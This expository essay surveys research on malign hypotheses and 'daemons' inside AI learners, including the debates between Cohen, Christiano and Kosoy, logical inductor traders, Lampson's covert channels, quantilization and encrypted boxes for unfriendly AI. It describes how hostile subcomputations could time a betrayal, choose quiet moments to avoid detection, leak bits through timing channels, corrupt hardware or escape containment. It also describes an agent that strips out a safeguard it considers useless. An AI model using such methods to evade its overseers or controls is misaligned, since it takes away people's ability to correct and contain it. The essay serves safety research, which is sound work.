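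It is easier to assume that the mixture contains a true hypothesis about one person than about the whole world. Kosoy notes in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* that a learner with enough computing power could include an exact model of a human mind and still be far from able to model the world exactly. Cohen and colleagues still expect some mismatch between any computer model and a real demonstrator, and leave approximate models to later work. They also have no general advice on estimating w, which the imitator's designers need in order to choose α.

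The fairness assumption may fail if asking takes time. An operator who needs ten minutes to reach the boiler room is not equivalent to an imitator that acts at once, and a hostile hypothesis could disagree at the moments when a delay would do the most damage.

### How many questions hostile hypotheses can force

Michael Cohen presented the theorems in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), and Paul Christiano replied with a hard case. There are 1,000 hypotheses, one of them true and the rest hostile, and 1,000 decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On 999 of these decisions, all but one of the hostile hypotheses and the true one predict the correct action. On the remaining decision, all 999 hostile hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action, and only the true one differs. Since exactly one hypothesis differs from the rest every time, and the agent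 can't tell when that hypothesis is right, it has to ask about every decision.

Cohen agreed with the conclusion but pointed out that the decisions are not quite identical, because earlier questions will have eliminated some hypotheses. The number of questions can grow in proportion to 1/w. An ordinary Bayesian mixture's total loss grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, so in this case it would lose about 10 bits against the true hypothesis. However, one of its errors could be the catastrophe.

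Christiano thought the true hypothesis might start with a weight w below 2^(−10^14), which would make asking 1/w questions hopeless. Cohen replied that nearly all the competing hypotheses would fail very early. At least half of those heavier than the truth would probably fail to predict even the paragraph Cohen was writing, so each observation could eliminate a large share of them. The agent can therefore let the demonstrator make every decision at first, while these hypotheses are eliminated. If half the remaining weight is wrong at each step, ten steps increase a small true weight about a thousandfold. Eventually the only competitors left are hypotheses that can predict correctly but will predict wrongly when an opportunity arises. The difficulty then depends on how much they outweigh the truth.

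Kosoy sketched a rule that makes this dependence explicit for a demonstrator who chooses 0 or 1 and never acts at random. Suppose the true hypothesis has a weight of at least δ and the hostile ones have a total weight of at most ε. The agent discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ. It then compares the total starting weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 with that of those that predict 1, and acts if one side leads by more than ε or if they all agree. Otherwise it asks the demonstrator. Removing all the hostile hypotheses could not reverse a lead of more than ε, so the other hypotheses would have made the same prediction without them.

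While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the two sides are nearly equal whenever the agent asks, so each answer eliminates about half of it. After that, each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis. The number of questions is roughly

log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If ε is 1/1,000 and δ is 1/1,000,000, this comes to about 1,010 questions, compared with a million if the number grew as 1/δ. Kosoy assumes asking is always safe, but says people should question this assumption.

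Christiano accepted this count of questions for predictable demonstrators. When demonstrators act partly at random, a hostile hypothesis can harm the agent through many small shifts in probability, and he expected the number of questions to grow as (ε/δ)² instead. With the same figures, that would be about a million questions. His larger worry was that ε/δ itself might be 2^100 or more.

### Does the truth need more bits than treachery?

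A ratio of 2^100 corresponds to a difference of 100 bits in length. Christiano argued that if models of the demonstrator were a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising for the intended model to need 100 bits more than an effective hostile one. Cohen's best guess was that the hostile model would be longer. It has to work out the truth and also decide when to betray the agent, so the part that works out the truth should be simpler than the whole. Christiano answered that the truth could still take more bits to write than the hostile model that contains it, because a short program can generate a longer one and run it.

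In a separate paper on whether imitation learners could cause human extinction, Cohen and Hutter argue that such takeovers by a subroutine are implausible. They may be right about typical imitation learners, but Christiano's point about short programs shows that the argument from simplicity is inconclusive.

A large ratio of hostile weight to true weight is also not enough to force many questions. Cohen noted that if one hostile hypothesis has a billion times the weight of the truth, a single question at the moment of betrayal eliminates it. To force a billion questions, the weight has to be spread over many hypotheses that betray at different times. Cohen doubted that it would be, because some moments are much better for betrayal than others, and a hypothesis gains nothing for itself by choosing a worse moment to help the rest exhaust the demonstrator. Christiano replied that a moment when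 many hypotheses attack is a bad one to choose, because the agent will notice the disagreement and ask, so competent hostile hypotheses would look for quieter moments. Neither argument is backed by a formal model.

Kosoy first dismissed the very large ratio. The ratio should be modest unless the laws of our universe become much more compressible when described as part of a hostile simulation. In that case, we are almost certainly in such a simulation, and its owners will probably turn it off after the attack anyway, so we would have bigger problems than AI. Christiano objected that the simplest program for making good predictions might reason about which parts of reality matter and concentrate on those. That would be a fact about prediction, and would not show that reality works this way.

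Kosoy later withdrew the argument. A hostile simulation can explain why the agent finds itself at a point worth attacking, which greatly shortens the bridge rule that connects the physics to the agent's observations. As a repair, Kosoy proposes choosing the physics by simplicity and the bridge rule by how easy it is to compute. The bridge rule would be a randomly wired machine, usually with many states. Long but easily computed rules would then carry little penalty, so a short rule would give a hostile hypothesis almost no advantage.

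Christiano feared that attackers could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. Kosoy thought many flaws would be harmless. If a prior unduly favours universes of a certain kind, it also favours simulators from those universes, who probably share the bias and will target universes like their own. This makes them less of a threat to everyone else. Kosoy's argument is plausible for a general preference for one sort of physics, but less so for a mistake that the simulators can recognise and exploit.

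A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* had earlier divided the task similarly. The agent first needs a prior that gives the truth about as much weight as the hostile hypotheses, and then a cautious way of acting when the hypotheses disagree. For the second part, the commenter suggested learning what a human teacher is trying to achieve only over periods when the hypotheses agree, and giving little weight to other periods. Hostile hypotheses can't always disagree with the truth, because each observed error lowers their weight. But if they have 2^100 times the truth's weight, relying on caution alone would require the agent to give up far too much.

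### Learners that run only one hypothesis

Most practical learning methods do not keep a ranked list of hypotheses. Training a neural network is more like searching for one hypothesis that fits well, and Christiano expected efficient methods to run a single hypothesis most of the time. An agent that asks only when its hypotheses disagree would never ask if it had just one, even if that one were hostile.

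The agreement rule may have to keep and run up to 1/α hypotheses. If α is 1/100,000, each decision could take 100,000 times as much computation as running a single hypothesis.

Kosoy hoped that efficient methods could consider several plausible hypotheses, since a hostile reasoner must be efficient too and must consider at least two worlds, its own and the one it is attacking. Christiano replied that nobody knows how to write such a reasoner down, and that its task is easier than the agent's because it considers a short list of possibilities, while the agent has to search widely enough to include the truth. Kosoy also suggested training a second model to make the opposite prediction each time, then comparing how difficult the two models were to train. If the opposite prediction is almost as easy to fit, the agent has a reason to ask. This would take much less computation than running every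 hypothesis, but there is no proof that the second model will be the true one when the first is hostile.

Deferring too often is also dangerous. Christiano asked whether many well-behaved systems might all stop to ask at the same time. A hostile hypothesis that can't make the agent do anything harmful may still be able to keep it from acting at all.

### An advisor who avoids traps

An imitator can at best match its demonstrator. The agent in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) instead tries to get as much reward as it can, and delegates some actions to an advisor. Its environment may contain *traps*, states that permanently reduce the reward it can get. Suppose that in one environment action a gives a reward of 1 every round and action b ends all rewards forever, and that in a second environment the effects are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in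 can't guarantee a good result in both, and an agent that explores at random eventually falls into every trap it encounters.

Kosoy's advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small fixed chance of choosing the best action. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its weight and follows the best plan under it for a while. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If the advisor would never take it under one of them, the agent delegates to the advisor. The agent also discards hypotheses whose weight falls below a threshold.

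The theorem limits the agent's regret, which is how much less reward it gets than the best possible policy would. If the agent plans 10,000 times as far ahead, the limit on its total regret grows about 1,000-fold, so the share of the possible reward it could lose falls to about a tenth of what it was. The number of delegations grows only about tenfold. The agent can therefore do much better than its advisor, even if the advisor chooses the best action only 1 per cent of the time.

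An agent following this rule asks for help less often than one following the agreement rule. In the earlier example, both hypotheses give both actions some probability, so the agent may take either without delegating. But the rule relies on the advisor never making a fatal mistake. Suppose an operator forgets to open the valve on one dangerous day in a thousand. An imitator that has learned this will leave the valve shut at about the same rate. Kosoy's agent will treat leaving it shut as something the advisor might do, and may then do so on every dangerous day.

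The theorem also covers only a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions, so it does not apply to a mixture of all programs, which is where the danger arises according to the malign prior argument. Its worst-case bound on regret grows roughly as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, which is a factor of a billion for a million hypotheses.

### Traders with budgets

Demski's policy selection, described earlier, relies on a logical inductor, which sets its probabilities through a market of traders. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical inductors in 2016. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the inductor's probability for it. The traders are programs that look at the prices each day and decide what to buy and sell. Some of them may be foolish or hostile, so the inductor gives them budgets:

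1. Number the traders, and make copies of each with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down any trade that could make a copy lose more than its budget, in any outcome that the proofs found so far leave open.
2. Combine the copies in one fund. Trader k with budget b gets a share of 2^-(k+b).
3. On day n, set prices at which the fund can't gain more than 2^-n dollars, however the open statements turn out.

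The fund can therefore never gain more than $1 in total. With these shares, all the copies together can lose at most $2, so no single copy can add more than $3 to the fund. Trader 10 with a budget of $3 has a share of 1/8,192, so at full size it can never win more than about $25,000 or lose more than $3. The same reasoning applies to every trader on the list, which includes all those whose programs run reasonably fast, so none of them can make unlimited profits while risking only a fixed amount. The prices therefore can't contain a mistake that such a trader could exploit for ever, because its profits would push the fund past its limit.

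Budgets limit a trader's losses but not the importance of the statements it trades in. A hostile trader can earn money for years by correcting other traders' mistakes, then stake all its winnings and its original $3 on the false statement that the valve can safely stay shut. If no other trader has enough money to oppose it, the agent sees a low probability of danger on the one day it matters. The trader then goes broke, much as a malign hypothesis loses its weight.

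The guarantee also doesn't constrain prices on any particular date. Somebody could replace every price from the first million days with nonsense, and the market would still meet the definition of a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days can't give any trader unlimited profits. This is a problem for policy selection, which relies on the inductor's early prices. Running the early stage for longer gives other traders more time to correct a hostile trader's influence on prices, but the agent may then learn more of the facts it was meant to ignore.

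## Can a computation act through the machine that runs it?

A proof of noninterference describes a program on an ideal computer, where a stored value changes only when an instruction changes it. A physical computer gets hot, gives off radio waves, varies in speed, and occasionally corrupts a stored bit. P1, the simplest of the four procedures described earlier, returns A whatever the subroutine returns. If a memory fault turns the stored A into a B before the agent acts, the agent does B, even though the proof about P1 is still correct. The seL4 proof has the same limit, because it assumes that the hardware works.

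Engineers have good defences against random faults. Suppose each stored copy of the action has a one in a million chance of going wrong on a given day. If the agent keeps three copies and follows the majority, the majority can be wrong only if at least two copies fail on the same day, which has a chance of about 3 in a trillion. But this assumes that the copies fail independently. A hostile subroutine may corrupt two copies at once if its activity can cause faults and it can influence where they occur.

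### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson asks how a customer can use someone else's program without it passing the customer's data to the program's owner. If the program does its job badly, its wrong answers are evidence of that, but a leak usually leaves no evidence.

The program could leak the data in obvious ways, by saving them for later, writing them to a file or sending a message. It could also hide information in the exact amount of its bill, since the owner must get a copy. Restricting the form of the bill reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Lampson's subtlest example is a program that varies how heavily it loads the computer, while another program measures the changes in speed. Lampson calls this a *covert channel*, because nobody intended it to carry information. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* explains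 that in a timing channel, the information lies in when something happens instead of what happens. P4 uses one by waiting s seconds before returning A.

Noise slows a covert channel but does not close it. Suppose the watching program reads each signal correctly only 60 per cent of the time. If the sender repeats a bit 101 times and the watching program takes the majority, the error rate falls to about 2 per cent. With 501 repetitions, it falls to a few in a million.

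Lampson considers forbidding a confined program to call any other program, but this is impractical because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposes instead letting the customer determine everything the program puts into its bill and its covert channels. For example, the customer could calculate the bill, and the program's owner could refuse the job if the amount was wrong. The operating system would enforce the customer's choices by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. This can add a lot of running time. If a job normally takes one second but occasionally takes 1,000, hiding the difference means making every run take 1,000 seconds.

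Someone also has to find all the channels first, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could do this for even a moderately complex system. He suggested a less demanding alternative, which is to limit how much information the covert channels can carry.

The channels that Lampson worried would leak secrets can also let a subroutine influence a decision. Suppose an agent never reads a subroutine's answer and acts on the best plan it can find in one second. If the subroutine slows down the computer they share, the agent examines fewer plans and may choose a different one.

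### Goals that concern only an ideal computer

Taylor, whose model of an agent's immune system appeared earlier, describes an agent that would neglect this kind of danger. The agent cares only about a mathematical world, such as what happens in an idealised computing environment, but it runs on a physical machine with faults. Taylor expects it to develop daemons and defences against them. It would guard against subagents corrupted by approximation errors, because those errors also occur in the ideal environment, but not against subagents that exploit hardware faults, which exist only in the physical machine.

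For example, suppose a safeguard against memory faults uses 1 per cent of the agent's computing time. The safeguard prevents nothing that matters to the agent's goal and wastes that time, so the agent removes it. A more intelligent agent would also remove it, since the decision involves no mistake about the world the agent cares about.

Taylor mentions a complication: efficient methods of reasoning about logical facts, such as logical inductors, usually learn partly from experience, which could reveal faults in the hardware. An agent that got two different answers to the same calculation would have a reason to trust its memory less. But a daemon has a motive to avoid causing visible faults until one matters. Taylor also suggests that the agent might be given a general motivation to have little impact on any world, including the physical one that its designers could not specify. This would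 require a definition of impact that covers a world the agent otherwise ignores.

### Daemons that bypass the agent's predictions

Kosoy distinguishes between Cartesian and non-Cartesian daemons. A Cartesian daemon acts through the agent's predictions, like the malign hypothesis that predicts low pressure on the day the boiler bursts. A non-Cartesian daemon acts through the hardware, for instance by corrupting the memory that holds the hypotheses' weights.

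Limits on a hypothesis's weight do little against the second kind. A hypothesis with a billionth of the total weight has almost no effect on the forecast, but the agent still runs it to get its prediction, and running it may be enough to let the daemon act through the machine.

Kosoy calls non-Cartesian daemons notoriously difficult and names two remedies that other designs could use, *quantilization* and homomorphic encryption. Quantilization limits how selectively the agent chooses what to run on an external computer. The agent starts with some ordinary distribution over programs, ranks the programs by how useful it expects them to be, and picks at random from, say, the top thousandth. This makes no program more than 1,000 times as likely as it was in the ordinary distribution. If one program in a billion from that distribution would attack the machine, the agent has at most a one in a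 million chance of picking such a program. An agent that always ran the top-ranked program would run an attacking one whenever it ranked first.

The protection weakens as the agent makes more choices. If each choice has a one-in-a-million chance of picking an attack, the chance of at least one attack in a million choices is about 63 per cent. The same odds apply to useful programs, so if only one program in a billion solves the agent's problem, the agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of picking it each time.

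### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) explains a simple cipher that illustrates the idea. The cipher encrypts a number from 0 to 9 by adding a random key from 0 to 9 and keeping only the last digit.

| | Message | Key | Encrypted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 3 | 8 | 1 |
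| Second number | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Sum, last digit only | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The computer receives only the 1 and the 9. It adds them and returns 0. The owner of the keys adds 8 and 5 to get 3, then subtracts 3 from 0, which gives 7 once the digits wrap round. The computer has added 3 and 4, but it can't determine either number, because each possible message would produce the same encrypted digit under exactly one key, and all the keys are equally likely.

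This cipher fails for multiplication. The computer would get 9 from 1 × 9, but the last digit of 3 × 4 is 2, and the owner can't get from 9 to 2 using only the keys. *Fully* homomorphic encryption handles both addition and multiplication. That is enough to run any program for a fixed number of steps, because any logic circuit can be built from additions and multiplications of single bits. Craig Gentry described the first such scheme in 2009.

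### An encrypted box

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Christiano proposes encrypting a dangerous program and running it without decrypting it. The computer follows the public instructions of an interpreter, which are the same for every program. Only the encrypted data differ, and without the key they look like random noise.

The guarantee follows from an argument by contradiction. Suppose the computer's heat, timing or radio emissions depended detectably on which program was inside. Someone could then measure them to tell an encrypted dangerous program from an encrypted harmless one of the same length. But if the encryption is secure, nobody without the key can efficiently tell the two apart, so the program has no efficiently detectable effect on the world. The argument covers every channel, including ones nobody has thought of, so it doesn't need a complete list of channels,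 which Lampson doubted anyone could produce.

An agent could use such a box to factorise 8,051. The hidden program writes its answer in encrypted form, and the computer multiplies the factors without decrypting them. The agent then decrypts one bit, which shows whether the product is 8,051, and decrypts the factors only if it is. In Christiano's own example, an AI called Hal has to write a successor that passes an automatic test of friendliness. The box destroys Hal before running the test. If the successor passes, the box runs it under encryption and decrypts only its output.

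The guarantee requires the hidden program to be well isolated from the secret key. Christiano warns that calculations with the key may leak traces of it as radiation, and that a very capable AI might recover these traces. He suggests doing these calculations on a quantum computer, or shredding the key and using further cryptography to reveal the final message. In 1943, a researcher at Bell Labs noticed a similar leak. A cipher machine was causing spikes on an oscilloscope elsewhere in the laboratory, and the spikes revealed the message. The machine used the same kind of cipher as the example above, which is perfectly secret in theory.

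The encryption also relies on unproved mathematics, because known schemes for ordinary computers assume that certain problems have no efficient solution. *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* explains that proving this would settle whether P equals NP, and that if the two are equal, all such assumptions are false. A false assumption would not by itself free the program, since some physical process would still have to extract the hidden information, but the encryption would no longer be guaranteed to prevent that.

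### What encryption costs

*FHE Can't Save Us*, a 2024 forum post that has since been revised, estimates that fully homomorphic encryption makes a computation between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times slower. An hour's work would take between six weeks and 114 years. The post also reports that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about 9 seconds, compared with nanoseconds for ordinary ones. That is billions of times slower, well outside the post's own range, so these figures are only a rough guide. The author thinks specialised chips might eventually reduce the slowdown to between 10 and 100 times, but only after several breakthroughs.

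*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* proposes replacing homomorphic encryption with *secure multi-party computation*, which two research groups developed in the 1980s. This method divides the data among at least three computers so that what any single computer holds reveals nothing about the data, even with unlimited computing power. Its security therefore doesn't depend on the unproved assumption that certain problems are hard to solve.

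Suppose the secret is 5, and numbers wrap round to 0 after 10. The owner picks a random slope, say 3, and draws a line that starts at 5. The line's next three values are 8, 0 and 3, and each computer gets one of them. Nobody can work out anything about where the line starts from one value, but any two determine it. To add a second secret, 4, the owner shares it in the same way with a slope of 2, which gives 6, 8 and 10. Each computer adds its two values, and the results, 3, 8 and 2, lie on a line that starts at 9, the sum of the secrets. The computers can also multiply secrets, but they have to exchange messages to do it.

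In a demonstration with Conway's Game of Life, this method took only three times as long as the ordinary program. But it kept all three sets of data on one computer, where a leak between them would defeat the purpose. The post recommends keeping the computers at least a kilometre apart, because people have confirmed leaks from isolated computers at up to 87.5 metres, and it warns that even a kilometre may not be enough. A message takes at least 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a calculation with a billion successive rounds of messages would wait about 55 minutes for them. An ordinary processor can do a billion simple steps in about a second.

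The simple version of the method also assumes that every computer follows the protocol, but a faulty one may not. The original protocols include extra steps to handle participants that deviate from it.

### Opening the box

A box that never returns anything is useless to an agent. Christiano notes that the program can still have influence by choosing among correct answers, as with the rocket designs. The test of friendliness raises a harder problem, and Christiano regards it as the weak point of his scheme.

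In the discussion of the post, a critic who researched proofs of friendliness thought it very unlikely that people would be able to verify a finished mind supplied by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly one themselves. The proofs the critic had in mind preserve the designers' good intentions while a program modifies itself, and would not detect bad intentions in a finished program. Christiano replied that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so people might need only a formal language for stating what friendliness is. He granted that this might be as hard as the original problem.

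Another participant argued that a program could gain leverage without any output, for example by creating extraordinary people inside the box whom the operators would not want to destroy. Christiano answered that if an AI can influence people without communicating, the danger exists even before anyone puts it in a box. Encryption hides what the program does, but people can still reason about what it might be doing, just as noninterference leaves an agent able to guess at a commitment without reading it.

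Limiting the answer to a few bits does not necessarily limit the harm it can do, as Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, which revisits Lampson's proposal to limit the capacity of covert channels. Unlike an ordinary program, a strategic one has a reason to leak the most damaging part of a customer's record. If the program and its owner share enough background knowledge, both can work out which fact that is without exchanging a message. The program then has to send only the value of that fact, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, and this may take a single bit.

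Schroeder de Witt concludes that a limit on capacity supports a claim about harm only if the sender is not strategic, the two parties lack the shared knowledge to single out a harmful fact, or the channel carries less information than the most harmful fact contains. The note gives an argument and no theorem, but the conclusion seems right for the boiler, where none of these conditions holds. A hostile subroutine is strategic by assumption, the agent already knows what the answer is about, and the choice about the valve takes only one bit.

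### Discarding a hypothesis before it acts

Kosoy has a design that is supposed to deal with both kinds of daemon in the same way. It uses infra-Bayesian physicalism, which lets the agent look for other agents inside each hypothesis. Kosoy first called the design PreDCA, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) gives its new name, Physicalist Superimitation. It works roughly as follows:

1. In each hypothesis, find the agent's *precursors*, meaning agents that could have prevented its program from running by acting differently.
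2. Discard the hypothesis if any precursor is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI.
3. In the hypotheses that remain, identify the human precursors and act on a combination of their goals.

If the boiler agent's true hypothesis is that programmers built it, the programmers are precursors because they could have decided not to build it. In a malign hypothesis, the owners of the simulation are precursors too, because they could have decided not to run it. The agent discards the malign hypothesis without waiting for a false prediction. Kosoy argues that this also removes non-Cartesian daemons, provided that attacking the hardware requires the agent to run something on its external computer, because the agent will already have discarded the hypotheses that would lead it to do so.

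That condition matters because an agent that has to simulate a hypothesis in detail to find its precursors has already run the hypothesis by the time it discards it. In a reply to a reader, Kosoy assumes that the agent's core computer is not powerful enough to attack itself. Attacks then count as harmful side effects of programs on the external computer, and the agent can have beliefs about these side effects, such as that the vast majority of programs are harmless. Kosoy hopes to find beliefs that make the agent neither too cautious to run programs nor too confident that running them is safe, and expects this to be easier if engineers make the hardware more secure.

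The reader also worried that a daemon might be hidden in the shortcuts an agent uses to update its hypotheses, rather than in a hypothesis itself. Kosoy replied that the agent would use an algorithm proved, or at least conjectured, to converge on the correct hypothesis with high probability. This satisfied the reader, but it limits the design to algorithms with such a proof or conjecture.

Kosoy acknowledges other weaknesses in the design. The definition of a precursor may have major conceptual holes. For instance, if a hypothesis makes it certain that the simulators create the agent, then it is contradictory to suppose that they didn't, and the definition may fail to identify them as precursors. Kosoy suggests also examining vaguer versions of the hypothesis, in which it is uncertain whether the simulators create the agent. There is also no concrete plan yet for a classifier that can tell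 humans from hostile simulators.

### A learner that ignores the side effects of thinking

In a separate proposal, Kosoy divides an agent into three modules. The *simulator* is a general-purpose computer for thought experiments. The *learner* selects what the simulator runs, reads the results, and finally writes a program. The *controller*, which is the only module connected to the outside world, then runs that program.

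The learner studies mathematics that a computer can work out, including how well different plans would do under the agent's starting beliefs about the physical world. Kosoy chose this subject because traps make it unsafe to learn about the physical world by trial and error. The learner can experiment freely in mathematics, as long as running a computation does no harm in itself.

The criterion for successful learning ignores harm caused by running a computation. If running a simulation teaches the learner an excellent way to control a boiler but also overheats the computer and starts a fire, the criterion counts only the better control.

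Kosoy argues for ignoring side effects partly because learning needs unlimited experiments, which an agent usually couldn't carry out if it had to consider every side effect. The learner also needs to be able to trust the simulator's results, so the criterion considers only copies of the learner that are connected to a working simulator. It makes a similar assumption about the controller, because otherwise the agent's inputs and outputs would lose their meaning. Kosoy concedes that ignoring side effects departs from updateless choice, but defends it with a principle Yudkowsky used for decision problems, that an agent can fairly be judged by what it decides but not by how it thinks.

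Kosoy also acknowledges that the ignored side effects might produce non-Cartesian daemons. During training, nothing inside the agent receives observations from the outside world, which arguably makes it unlikely that anything there could learn to attack a computer. After training, any danger would come from the particular algorithm that the controller runs, which the criterion does take into account. The agent might also be able to modify itself to become safer, though Kosoy thinks this would probably require carefully chosen starting beliefs.

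The argument about training is the weakest of these. It reduces the danger, but the criterion treats the simulator much as Taylor's agent treats its ideal computer, so it gives the learner no reason to protect the physical computer. The simulator is also part of the outside world, and a program that can run experiments on it may learn something about the hardware even without sensors.
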